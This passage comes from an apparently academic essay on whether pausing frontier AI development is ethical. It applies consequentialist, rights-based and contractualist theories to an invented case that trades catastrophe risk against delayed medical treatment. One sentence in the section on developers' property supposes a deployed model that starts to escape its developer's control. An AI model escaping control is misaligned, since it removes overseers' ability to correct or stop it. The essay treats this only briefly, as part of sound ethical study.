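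Bostrom's own formula offers a partial remedy. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and officials who applied it years later would get the same level if the death rate and the pace of safety research had not changed. If research stopped, waiting would no longer make a launch safer, so under the formula the pause would end at once unless the risk was still above 97 per cent. An agreement that stated such a level in advance would be harder to extend out of habit, although officials could still argue about whether the risk had fallen that far.

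On the person-affecting view, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters greatly. In the hypothetical case, lowering the risk from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent adds 7 years to a life expectancy of about 1,372. A permanent halt would reduce that life expectancy to 40, so about a one in 200 chance of one would cancel the gain. With a 3 per cent discount rate, a chance of about one in 85 would cancel it.

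On the impersonal view, a very long pause is much less worrying unless it is literally permanent. A two-century ban would deprive everyone alive today of AI's benefits, but it would take up only a tiny fraction of a billion-year future. Two consequentialists can therefore agree on how likely a pause is to last for generations and still disagree about whether to risk it.

### Does it matter who bears the risk?

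Adding up deaths takes no account of who dies. A consequentialist can account for this by giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them cannot wait for the odds of success to improve.

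This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If the badly off are those who die before having a full life of about 70 years, the young have the stronger claim, and they also have more reason to wait. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because a longer life in good health would be worth having at any age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

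His argument also depends on the benefits reaching the people whose interests he invokes. If new treatments went first to those who could pay, poor people would share the danger of a rushed launch while others got most of the benefit. Giving priority to the worse off would then favour a longer pause, or at least a guarantee of access before anyone launched.

In the invented case, giving extra weight to the worse off would not change the result. The patients' deaths would have to count 500 times as much as other people's to balance 40 million deaths. Few prioritarians would give them nearly that much weight, and many of the people a catastrophe would kill are also poor or ill.

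Equality helps them even less. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no inequality behind, so nobody can sensibly care about equality alone. As one value among several, it might make the 80,000 deaths count for somewhat more, because the patients die while others benefit from the pause. It could also matter when choosing between two pauses that each cause 8,000 deaths. A consequentialist who wants equal chances will prefer the pause that spreads the risk over 8 billion people, but one who looks only at how lives turn out will count 8,000 deaths either way. On the second view, the patients would have a special claim only if they were already worse off, as sick people often are.

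The harm to patients may matter more for its side effects than for the deaths themselves. Suppose it causes a public backlash that lowers the chance of an equally valuable later pause by 10 per cent. The expected loss is a tenth of 40 million, or 4 million lives, which is 50 times the number of patients who die. A consequentialist therefore has a strong reason to exempt medical research from the pause or to pay for faster trials. Even without the risk of backlash, a consequentialist should want to do so if it saves patients and reduces safety only slightly.

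But most of that reason depends on the patients learning that the pause delayed their treatment. If they never did, there would be no backlash or lost trust, and their claim would shrink to 80,000 deaths in a sum of 40 million. They probably would never find out, so the prospect of backlash gives them little protection.

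## Does a pause violate anyone's rights?

If the patients in the invented case have a right against what the pause does to them, that right protects them even if they never learn that their treatment was delayed. A consequentialist need only compare 80,000 deaths with 40 million, but a rights theorist also has to ask what the developers did to the patients and whether the developers were entitled to do it.

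### Harm or risk?

Almost everyone who believes in rights accepts that people have a right not to be killed or injured by others. But most of the ten million patients will survive the delay, and everyone will probably survive the remaining 1.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether developers wrong the survivors depends on whether people also have a right not to be put at risk.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that there was a right against harm but none against risk. Thomson (1990) describes a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips his light switch. One evening, through unforeseeable coincidences, this sends a flash of electricity through the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. The man is not to blame, but Thomson holds that he infringed his neighbour's claim against harm, and even that he ought not to have flipped the switch. She had been more lenient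 about a similar case in an earlier essay, *Imposing Risks*, which appears in her 1986 collection. In that essay, she imagines turning on her stove and killing her neighbour by a freak accident. She says that she ought not to have caused the death but that it was permissible to turn on the stove.

If someone plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun does not fire, Thomson sees no harm and so no infringed claim. The act is still wrong, because it imposes a high risk for no good reason. She has two main doubts about adding a claim against risk itself. First, a man who throws a log onto a highway would infringe the claim of everyone who might conceivably have come along and tripped, including someone who was in Hong Kong that day. Second, he imposes no single risk, because a person who trips might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

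Smith argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) that the victim of the roulette would surely think the player had violated his rights. A bystander could also have used force to stop the game. Thomson's position is even stranger when applied to frontier AI. It implies that a developer that runs a 1.5 per cent risk of killing everyone infringes no claim unless the catastrophe happens, when nobody would be left to make a claim.

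*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) defends the right that Thomson rejects, and applies it to every risk of harm, however small. McCarthy still allows some risks, because he denies that rights are absolute. If a man suddenly needs a little of his neighbour's medicine to save his life, and she is away on holiday, he may take it, though he infringes her right and owes her compensation. McCarthy borrows from Thomson the idea that an infringement is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain harm of one unit. The pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify the tiny risk it imposes on people who live near the road. Speeding needs a better reason, such as an injured passenger,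 and in normal circumstances nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

The best objection is that such a right seems to be worth very little. Making toast carries a minute risk of burning down the house next door, and on McCarthy's view the desire for toast is enough to override the neighbours' rights. Smith finds it jarring that anyone's rights could be overridden so easily. Worse, a game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers imposes no more risk than the toaster does, and people may enjoy it just as much, but only making toast is permissible. McCarthy replies that the player intends the risk while the cook merely foresees it. Smith answers with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the game because someone has offered him toast for doing so. He has no wish to endanger anybody, but his act is hardly better than playing for pleasure.

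In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away some of a person's freedom even if it never harms them. A trap in a field removes the option of stepping safely on that spot, whether or not the walker knows about it, and a drunk driver removes safe options from everyone nearby. Reviewing the book for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Kenneth Simons offers the counterexample of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge may kill the patient at any time, and nothing he chooses to do will make that more or less likely. In Simons's view, the surgeon has seriously wronged him without making any of his choices less safe. An earlier Jotwell review (2013) criticized the idea that risk limits someone's options as doubly metaphorical.

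An AI catastrophe is much more like the sponge than the trap, because most people cannot make themselves safer from it by staying indoors or moving house. Oberdiek's account works better for the local dangers that a pause may leave in place, such as vulnerable software at a hospital, which a patient could avoid if she knew about it and had another hospital nearby.

Oberdiek also has useful advice on how to describe a risk. Those who impose it should use the gravest description, because a milder one would be hard to justify to the people in danger. For example, the risk of a mine should be described as the risk to the miners, not the average risk to everyone in coal country. By the same rule, the developers in the invented case should say that the delay adds 0.8 percentage points to each patient's risk of death. Averaged over the world population, the same 80,000 deaths add 0.001 percentage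 points to each person's risk, which sounds negligible. Simons asks how far to take this rule. A six-month delay is very likely to kill some of the most seriously ill patients, and Oberdiek's rule does not settle whether the developers must describe the risk as the risk to those patients.

McCarthy's version is the most useful for judging a pause, since developers have to decide based on risks, before the outcomes are known. But the right he describes seldom settles a question by itself. It obliges people who impose a risk to justify it and usually to compensate for it.

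### The paralysis problem

Driving, cooking and keeping a dog all put other people at some risk. If every such risk infringed a right, and infringing a right were never permissible, nearly all action would be forbidden. So would nearly all inaction by people whose job is to prevent accidents. AI developers would be forbidden both to pause and to continue, since either choice puts somebody at risk. Philosophers call this general difficulty the paralysis problem.

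*The Paralysis Argument* extends the difficulty to effects that nobody can foresee. Ordinary actions have large long-run consequences, so strict rules against doing harm seem to require us to do as little as possible. A pause that changes when millions of people travel and whom they meet will lead to some fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, but so will a decision not to pause. Since nobody can tell which choice will lead to more of these effects, they don't help us choose.

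One possible solution is a threshold, so that people have a right against high risks but not low ones. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive the limit, and that it is implausible to set one without regard to the benefits of the risky activity. People could also evade any fixed limit. If the threshold is one in 500,000, someone can load one chamber of a six-shooter, mix it with 99,999 empty ones, pick one at random and fire it at a stranger. The stranger's chance of death is one in 600,000, so under this threshold the shooter infringes no right.

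Thresholds also give people an incentive to spread a risk over more people. Smith changes the numbers in McCarthy's example of a man who has a toxic chemical to dump. Dumping it in a pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while dumping it in a river gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two risks, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right, although dumping it in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody. A developer could similarly keep each person's risk from cyberattacks below the threshold and still expect thousands of deaths across the world.

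Smith keeps the threshold but counts a risk as high when the harm would be a normal result of the act, meaning one that needs no special explanation. A gun going off in a game of roulette needs none, however many empty guns were in the pile, but toast burning down a neighbour's house does. On this account, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might have counted as an abnormal result of a security test. After several such incidents, another would need much less explanation, so a developer that repeated the test without changing anything would be imposing a high risk even if break-ins remained rare. This seems right, but the account has an awkward consequence in the river case. If fences and penalties usually keep people out of the water, dumping the chemical may infringe nobody's right, even with the same 63 per cent chance that somebody gets past them and is harmed. Smith accepts this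 as a limit of what individual rights can explain.

The threshold could instead depend on how much care people take. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, argues for a right against pollution that covers only risks someone imposes negligently, recklessly or intentionally. By that standard, a careful driver infringes no one's rights, but a developer that keeps training after finding a serious fault in its safeguards probably does, and it could avoid this by stopping to repair the fault. However, developers also know about the remaining 1.5 per cent risk. Whether imposing a known risk is reckless depends on whether there is a good enough reason for it, so the argument returns to weighing burdens against benefits.

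Sune Holm examines both strategies, thresholds and non-absolute rights, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). He finds serious practical problems with each, and thinks paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone gives an adequate account of the threshold. He may be right about everyday risks such as using a toaster, but the risks in the invented case are much larger. A 1.5 per cent chance of death is 15,000 times a one-in-a-million risk, and the patients' extra 0.8 per cent is 8,000 times as large. A threshold only has to be below about 17 per cent to rule out ordinary Russian roulette, so a defender of thresholds could still try to set one above both risks. But few people would call a 1.5 per cent chance of killing a stranger trivial in any other setting.

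### Nozick and the epileptic driver

Robert Nozick raised much of this in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. He starts by asking why a society should forbid harmful acts when it could let people commit them and compensate their victims. Part of his answer is that if anyone could break an arm and pay for it, everyone would fear having an arm broken, and no arm-breaker would compensate the people he had only frightened. Another part is that paying victims just enough to cover their loss would leave the whole gain from the exchange with the person who forced it on them.

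Risky acts are harder to judge because most of them harm nobody. Nozick could find no principled way, within a theory of natural rights, to decide how small a probability of harm is small enough. Forbidding every risk would leave people very little freedom, but allowing every risk on condition of later compensation would not help victims when those who harmed them could not pay. He therefore lets people forbid some risky activities if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

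Robert Nozick gives the example of an epileptic who is banned from driving because he might have a seizure at the wheel, though he might never hurt anyone if he drove. Driving is an ordinary part of life, and without it he may struggle to get to work. The people made safer by the ban must therefore compensate him for this disadvantage, perhaps by helping with taxi fares. They need not pay the whole fare, since he saves what he would have spent on a car. Someone banned from playing Russian roulette on his neighbours gets nothing, because the ban does not leave him worse placed than other people to lead a normal life.

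Nozick's principle of compensation would entitle frontier developers to little under a compulsory pause, because hardly anyone trains frontier models and a company that has to stop for six months can go on selling the ones it has. Patients would lose something far more ordinary, treatment for an illness. As Nozick states it, the principle protects only people whose own risky activity others forbid, so it does not strictly cover patients who were waiting for somebody else's research. But its rationale is that people who make themselves safer by disadvantaging others should not leave those others to bear the loss. That is at least as good a reason to help the patients, who were not endangering anyone, as to compensate developers.

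Smith doubts that it matters morally whether an activity is common. Using a toaster would be no more dangerous if few people owned one, and Russian roulette would be no more acceptable if it were an old custom. His objection is about which risks people may impose, but it also raises a problem for basing compensation on how common the banned activity is. Training powerful models could become as common as running a website, which would strengthen developers' claim to compensation under a ban without making their work any safer.

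### Doing harm and allowing it

The argument so far depends on treating delay as something developers do to patients. Developers might reply that the disease does the harm and that they have only stopped trying to cure it. Most rights theorists think that doing harm, such as pushing a man into a river, is harder to justify than allowing it, such as by failing to throw him a rope.

Fiona Woollard defends the distinction in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) by asking what it takes for our bodies and belongings to be truly ours. They would not be ours if other people could damage them whenever this was useful, or if we had to hand them over whenever someone else needed them more. We therefore need both protection from harm and some freedom not to help. The argument for the freedom not to help applies less naturally to a company, which has no body to protect and no life of its own to lead. A company's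 freedom not to help has to rest on the freedom of the people who own it or work there.

Stopping help that has already begun is harder to classify. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan describes a boy who holds back a flood with his finger in a dike, gets tired and hungry, and goes home. The boy lets the town drown. McMahan also describes a worker who seals a leaking pipe full of poison and comes back a year later to remove the seal. The worker kills the people who drink the water, although he too has only undone his own good deed. His seal needed nothing more from him, whereas the boy's protection lasted only as long as he kept supplying it. Woollard's answer depends more on ownership. Someone who removes a barrier that belongs to him may merely allow the harm it was preventing, but someone who removes a barrier that belongs to the victim does the harm.

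### When a developer stops its own work

A developer that halts its own research stops using its staff and computers on work that might have led to a treatment. This isn't withdrawing aid, because the treatment does not exist yet. Drug companies regularly abandon promising projects, often because the market looks too small. Patients may be angry or heartbroken, but no one thinks the company has attacked them. If companies may abandon projects for financial reasons, they may presumably also do so to avoid a catastrophe.

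The patients' claim is therefore weak in this case, though some patients have a stronger one. A developer may have promised a hospital that it would finish the work, or persuaded people to share their medical records on the understanding that they would benefit. It may also have bought and shelved a rival's project, in which case it has taken away help that someone else would have provided, rather than simply chosen not to help.

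The number of developers who pause matters to a consequentialist, but it does not turn allowing harm into doing harm. If three developers stop together, each has still only stopped its own work, although the patients have lost three possible helpers instead of one. If the three also agree to deny chips or models to a medical company that wants to continue, they are obstructing someone else's help and need a much better justification.

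### Models that stay in use

A developer that keeps a dangerous model running throughout the pause does more than allow the harm the model causes. The company supplies the electricity, computers and staff that the model needs every day, and takes money for the results. If the model breaks into a bank's systems, the developer has contributed to the break-in, even if it changed nothing during the pause.

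Some of the harm will come through criminals, but Thomson would not accept a developer's defence that they alone cause it. In one of her examples, a man asks his neighbour on a blistering day whether it is hot enough for him, and the neighbour flies into a rage and shoots the postman in the foot. Thomson holds that the man's remark caused the injury, even though the neighbour chose to shoot and the man was plainly not at fault. A developer that has read reports of how criminals misuse its model cannot claim to be innocent in the way the man was. Developers can also cause harm jointly when several companies' models contribute to the danger. Thomson says that if two people pour poison into a lake at the same time, neither using enough to kill the fish alone, they jointly cause the deaths.

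The remaining risk does not show that the pause violates anyone's rights. Suppose that the three developers' existing models account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points of risk that remain in the invented case. The developers impose that 1.2 per cent whether or not they pause training. An outsider can object to it either way, but her objection is to running the models. The pause only removes a separate danger. A driver who stops texting but keeps speeding has not wronged anyone by putting down the phone, but he cannot answer a complaint about his speed by pointing out that he stopped texting.

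A pause predictably keeps the old model in service longer, because at full speed a newer one would have replaced it by now. But the developer can switch off the old model, or restrict the uses that make it dangerous, without restarting training. Each further month is therefore a new decision to run it, which the developer has to justify by the good the model is doing.

A pause is at fault when it leads a developer to add risk. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause might do this, because it would move all computing power to serving customers, and companies would then run more copies of existing models. If the extra copies increase the danger to outsiders, the companies are imposing a risk that they would not have imposed without the pause, and they cannot defend it by saying that the models already existed.

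### Services that people already depend on

Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have developers restrict access to dangerous models already on the market. Such a pause can take away a service people rely on. For example, a rural hospital might use an AI service to read scans at night and no longer employ a night radiologist because the service was better and cheaper. If the developer cuts off access on a Friday evening, a patient with a bleed in the brain may die before anyone reads her scan.

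On McMahan's account, the developer looks rather like the boy at the dike, since its service protects patients only while the company keeps running it. But the hospital let its radiologist go because the developer offered a replacement and took payment for it, whereas the boy's town had not dismantled its own flood defences on his advice. A sudden withdrawal therefore leaves patients worse off than if the service had never existed. The case against withdrawal can be stronger still if the hospital has bought a copy that runs on its own machines. If the developer disables that copy remotely, it does harm, because it removes a protection that belonged to the hospital.

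The patients have a much stronger claim here than they would against a developer that stops its own research. They have no claim to the service forever, but they can ask for time to replace it. If the hospital needs three months to hire someone, three months' notice would meet most of the objection, as would a restricted version that only reads scans. A developer that discovers an immediate danger may have to act faster, but it should then try to find the hospital a temporary substitute, because it encouraged the dependence that makes the withdrawal dangerous.

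### Bans on other people's research

A government that forbids others to develop a treatment prevents willing people from helping the sick, which goes further than declining to help them itself. Similarly, someone who holds back a swimmer on his way to a drowning man bears a responsibility for the death that an idle spectator does not. Even if the government's motive is excellent, a patient can fairly say that without the ban somebody would have been working on her treatment.

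The strength of her claim depends on whether the forbidden research is itself dangerous. Nobody has a right to be rescued by whatever means it takes. The police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside needs to reach hospital, because the driver has no right to run people over. If the only way to develop the treatment were to train a model that might kill everyone, she could not demand that others accept that danger for her sake. But if researchers could use existing models, or a narrow one that only predicts how molecules fold, a ban on their work would obstruct her rescue without making anyone safer. Her right against the government would then be about as strong as any claim a pause creates.

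In practice, medical projects may be hard to tell apart from general-purpose ones. A company might call its general-purpose model a medical project to get round the ban, and a model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. These are good reasons to inspect medical projects, and perhaps to refuse some of them, but they do not justify refusing them all to avoid the work of inspection.

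### Developers' liberty and property

Developers also have rights. They own their chips and employ researchers, many of whom care a great deal about the work. A voluntary pause infringes none of these rights, though it may disappoint shareholders. A compulsory pause restricts what companies may do with their property and what scientists may study.

Owning something does not include the right to endanger other people with it. It would be odd to say that a law against firing rifles across playgrounds takes away part of a rifle owner's property. Lercher pairs his right against pollution with a liberty to act in ways that do not negligently, recklessly or intentionally impose risks on others. Developers can claim the same liberty, but it gives full protection only to safe research and hardly any to dangerous training. Whether a pause violates their rights therefore depends on which kind of project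 it stops.

A theory of rights can also explain why a government may use force here. According to McCarthy, people may use proportionate force to prevent someone from impermissibly infringing another person's right, and much the same reasoning supports punishment by the state. A government may therefore halt a training run that imposes an unjustified risk on millions of people, but it may not seize a company because one experiment looked doubtful. Burri (2019), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, examines the harder case of someone whose risky activity is permissible but then threatens harm. A developer that has followed every rule may be in that position if its model starts to escape, but whatever the developer deserves, the government would not have to let the model go.

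A time limit makes the restriction much easier to justify. Leaving chips idle for six months costs the company money, and the chips lose value in the meantime, but the company still owns them and can use them again when the pause ends. If officials renewed the pause year after year, it would come closer to taking the property and would need stronger evidence of danger.

### When a large danger overrides a right

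Some rights theorists reject overriding rights even for very large benefits. Nozick comes close to this view, though he allows that averting a "catastrophic moral horror" might justify a violation, and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. That question is hard to avoid when judging a pause. The death of everyone is a catastrophic moral horror if anything is, but it is not obvious that slightly reducing the chance of it counts as averting one.

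Thomson gives a sense of where the limits might lie. She thinks one may flip a switch that saves five lives but gives a neighbour a very minor burn, though not if the burn would permanently disable him. She also accepts that an act that infringes a claim can be permissible because it gives people a good chance of some benefit, even if the benefit never comes. A pause could therefore be justified even if the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would never have happened.

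In the invented case, the pause averts 500 expected deaths for every one it causes, far better than five to one. But some people who believe in rights won't let small benefits to billions of people add up without limit. McCarthy, citing Thomson, mentions that some infringements may also have to meet the condition that at least one person gains more than the right-holder loses. Each ordinary person gains 0.5 percentage points of safety. The condition is therefore met if we count a patient's net loss of 0.3 points, but not if we count the 0.8 points she loses from the delay alone.

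Which figure is right depends on whether the developers could have achieved the safety benefit without delaying the medical work. If any possible pause would also stop the medical work, it is fair to weigh the benefit against the delay. If the developers could have exempted the medical work without reducing safety, the delay protected nobody. They cannot then subtract the half point, because the patients would have received that benefit anyway. Nor does the danger override the patients' right, since there was no need to infringe it.

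The same test applies to the people who want to carry on. A developer may say that the benefits of AI override everyone's right against the remaining 1.5 per cent risk. It would have to show that the benefits are great enough, which is possible, and that people could not have had most of them more safely by waiting, which is considerably harder. (Whether anyone may impose that 1.5 per cent at all also depends on the baseline.)

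### What remains owed

A right still has force when a greater danger overrides it. In 1910 a Minnesota court made a ship's owner pay for the damage the ship did to a dock while sheltering from a storm, even though the crew had been right to save the more valuable ship. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, answers the objection that nobody can owe compensation for damage they were permitted to do. Without payment, he argues, the dock's owner would have to bear a large cost to save another person's commercial property, far more than people ordinarily owe strangers. Duties to rescue usually arise only when someone's life or another fundamental interest is in imminent danger, and require only a small sacrifice.

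Patients who accept an extra 0.8 per cent chance of death for everyone else's safety have also given more than most people think they owe strangers. Steel thinks the case for compensation may be different when the damage saves a life instead of a ship, so the comparison with the dock is imperfect. But the patients' own lives are at stake too, and the people who are safer because of the pause are far better able to share the burden than the patients.

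McCarthy thinks it is usually enough to compensate those who suffer harm. If full compensation is guaranteed, bearing the risk leaves a person no worse off, and nobody has to work out probabilities. This sensible rule fails here because nobody can identify the patients who died because of the delay, and a catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Compensation therefore has to reach everyone at risk while they are alive, for instance as better care for all ten million patients during the pause, or quicker trials after it.

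Developers also owe the patients an attempt to get their consent. McCarthy holds that someone who is about to permissibly infringe a right should first seek consent, unless even asking would be unduly onerous, but need not obtain it. Developers cannot ask ten million people, many of whom do not yet know that they are ill, but they can contact the main patient organisations. They also owe it to the patients to end the pause once the reason for it has gone. If the safety work is finished four months into a six-month agreement, the danger no longer overrides anyone's right during the remaining two months.

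## Can the risk be justified to each person who bears it?

A developer could accept that it owes the patients compensation and still be unable to give one of them a good reason to put up with the pause. Contractualists think the pause is right only if each patient can be given such a reason. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle that allows it.

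### One complaint at a time

Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that, under contractualism, a person may reject a principle only because of what it would do to her. She can't object that it would be bad for a great many people, or for the world in general. Her objection must also be reasonable, and it isn't if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on somebody else. A contractualist therefore compares the strongest complaint that any one person has against each policy and picks the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest, regardless of how many people share each complaint.

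In one of Scanlon's examples, a man is trapped and in severe pain under the live wires of a television transmitter. Rescuers could free him now by cutting off a World Cup match for twenty minutes, or leave him for an hour until it ends. Scanlon says they must free him at once, even if hundreds of millions of people are watching. A consequentialist who added up the viewers' disappointment would have to leave him until the match ended if the audience were large enough.

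A pause improves ordinary people's chance of staying alive, so they have more at stake than watching a football match. But it worsens the patients' chance of staying alive, so a contractualist needs a way to compare these chances.

### Judging a pause by people's prospects

One way to answer this question is to judge each policy ex ante, by the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows the outcome. The strength of a person's complaint about a risk is then the harm multiplied by its probability. Frick (*Contractualism and social risk*, 2015) defends this approach with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

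Frick recommends the second vaccine because it offers every child the better prospect. Rüger (2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*) illustrates this by scoring a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The second vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first. Anyone choosing for a single child would choose the second, and Frick sees no reason to choose differently for a million. If a child dies, the doctors can honestly tell her parents that they did what was best for her on the evidence they had.

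In the invented case, the pause leaves each patient 0.3 percentage points worse off on balance, while full speed would leave everyone else 0.5 points worse off. Measured by these losses, a patient's complaint against the pause is weaker than anyone else's complaint against full speed, so the patients cannot reasonably reject the pause.

If the delay added 1.2 points to each patient's risk instead of 0.8, her complaint would be 0.7. She could then reject the pause, as she could at any added risk above 1.0, even though at 1.2 points the pause would still avert 40 million expected deaths and cause only 120,000. The number of patients doesn't matter either. Ten patients with a complaint of 0.7 points each could block the pause just as ten million could, although the expected number of deaths among the ten would be well below one.

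These verdicts also depend on measuring a complaint by how much someone loses. Scanlon's early work instead emphasised how badly off the losers end up, and by that measure the patients could reject even the original pause. If we count only catastrophe and delay, that pause leaves them with a 2.3 per cent risk of death, while full speed leaves nobody with a risk above 2.0 per cent.

### A pause that exempts medical research

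Contractualists compare a policy with every available alternative, and developers usually have more than two options. Suppose they could exempt medical research from the pause. The treatment would then arrive on time, but everyone's risk of catastrophe would rise from 1.5 to 1.6 per cent. For each policy, the table shows each person's risk and the strongest complaint, measured against the alternative that would be best for the person complaining.

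| Policy | Risk to an ordinary person | Risk to a patient | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5 points, from an ordinary person |
| Pause without an exemption | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7 points, from a patient |
| Pause that exempts medical research | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.1 points, from an ordinary person |

The pause with the exemption is easily the best of the three on the ex ante view. But the exemption adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk for each of 8 billion people, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and it saves only 80,000 patients. A consequentialist would consider this a terrible exchange. A contractualist can reply that no ordinary person takes on more than 0.1 percentage points of risk, while each patient is spared 0.8. Accepting that reply with 8 million expected deaths at stake means accepting contractualism in its purest form, and many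 people who admire Scanlon's treatment of Jones would hesitate to do so.

The idea of saving those most at risk is familiar from medicine. Public health officials must often choose between a measure that slightly lowers the risk for very many people and one that greatly helps the few in most danger. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions about many such choices, but doubts that it can fit them all and concludes that it cannot provide a complete ethics of risk.

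### Who knows that they are a patient?

The ex ante verdict on a pause can depend on whether doctors have already diagnosed the patients who need the treatment. Suppose the developers decide on the pause before anyone can tell who those patients will be. Each of the world's 8 billion people then has a one in 800 chance of being a patient, so the delay adds about 0.001 points to each person's risk, far less than the half point that the pause removes. Nobody has a complaint, and nobody would have one even if the delay added 1.2 points to a patient's risk instead of 0.8. Once doctors have diagnosed the patients, the same pause might be wrong.

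Rüger considers this kind of result fatal to Frick's version. In one of his examples, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, one ordinary and 25 made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, leaving their occupants with fairly minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism implies that you should save her, since her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

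Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Rüger scores life after the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10, so each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view now implies that you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that permissible, and it is hard to disagree.

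Frick does expect decision-makers to look for the people who will lose, unless finding them would be too burdensome. This would stop a developer from avoiding complaints by declining to ask hospitals who is waiting for the treatment. But it doesn't help when the information is impossible to get, as with the opaque boxes or people who have not yet fallen ill.

### Judging a pause by how lives turn out

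The alternative is to judge policies ex post, by what happens to people in the end. Sophia Reibetanz argued for this in 1998 with a story, retold by Suikkanen, about an unexploded mine in a village field. A hundred labourers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. Only you can remove it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. The mine injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

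On the ex ante view, you may stay in bed, because each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of the injury and so has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. Reibetanz thinks this is plainly wrong. You know that somebody will be maimed, but not who. His identity isn't morally relevant, so not knowing it is no reason to discount his complaint.

In the invented case, some of the ten million patients will almost certainly die because of the delay. On Reibetanz's reasoning, a patient who dies has a complaint worth a whole life. The pause is far less certain to save anyone, because it has only a one in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If we discount that benefit to half a per cent of a life, the patient's complaint is about 200 times as strong and the pause is wrong. It would remain wrong with far fewer patients, because even among 125 there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one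 death, assuming that their risks are independent.

It may seem unfair to discount only one side's deaths. But if we also count the death of someone killed in the catastrophe at full value, there is a death on each side, so the complaints are equal and the developers can't use the ex post view to decide what to do. Either way, the view is poorly suited to a danger that will probably harm nobody but might kill everyone.

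Francis's conclusion is much more favorable to the pause. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few, contrary to the most popular versions of both views. He works from partial aggregation, which holds that many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a graver one, but trivial harms never can. On this approach, the viewers' disappointment could never add up to enough to justify leaving Jones in pain, but the danger to 8 billion lives could outweigh the patients' deaths. Partial aggregation is probably closest to what most people believe, but it brings back the adding up that Scanlon wanted to avoid.

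### Fried's objection

The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that contractualists have no good option, because the ex ante view proves too little and the ex post view proves too much.

The ex ante view is too weak because it makes contractualism give much the same answers as adding up costs and benefits. Someone who doesn't know how a policy will affect her in particular will usually prefer whatever is best on average. Fried allows an exception when people know in advance that the risks are unevenly spread, as with diagnosed patients, but she thinks such cases are uncommon for bodily harm.

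The ex post view would rule out almost every useful activity, including building a bridge, because almost every such activity eventually kills or maims somebody who could have rejected it had she known. It would presumably also rule out full-speed AI development, since criminals would use the new models and badly hurt some of their victims. The invented case leaves those victims out. If we include them, full speed and the pause each leave at least one person's life ruined, and a contractualist who gave every such person a veto could approve neither. The economist and philosopher John Broome called this "moral gridlock".

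Some contractualists try to avoid this problem by giving complaints their full weight only when the harm is certain. Fried replies that no harm is certain in real life, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. She also points out that we can describe the same act in two ways. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, we can say that it poses a tiny risk to each or that we expect ten deaths. Likewise, each patient's 0.8 per cent risk and the 80,000 expected deaths among them describe the same fact, so neither description can show by itself that the pause is acceptable.

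Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Someone who came through full-speed development unharmed could then still complain about the extra risk, which seems right. But her complaint would be much weaker than that of a patient who died, so a contractualist would have to decide how much weight to give it.

Contractualism therefore cannot replace a judgement about numbers when the choice is between a certain loss to some people and a small chance of losing everybody, though this doesn't show that the patients' complaints are unimportant. Contractualism is more useful for choosing among pauses that are about equally safe. If two pauses lower the risk of catastrophe by the same amount, but one puts the whole burden on the patients, they can reasonably reject that one on either version.

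### Hansson's fair exchange

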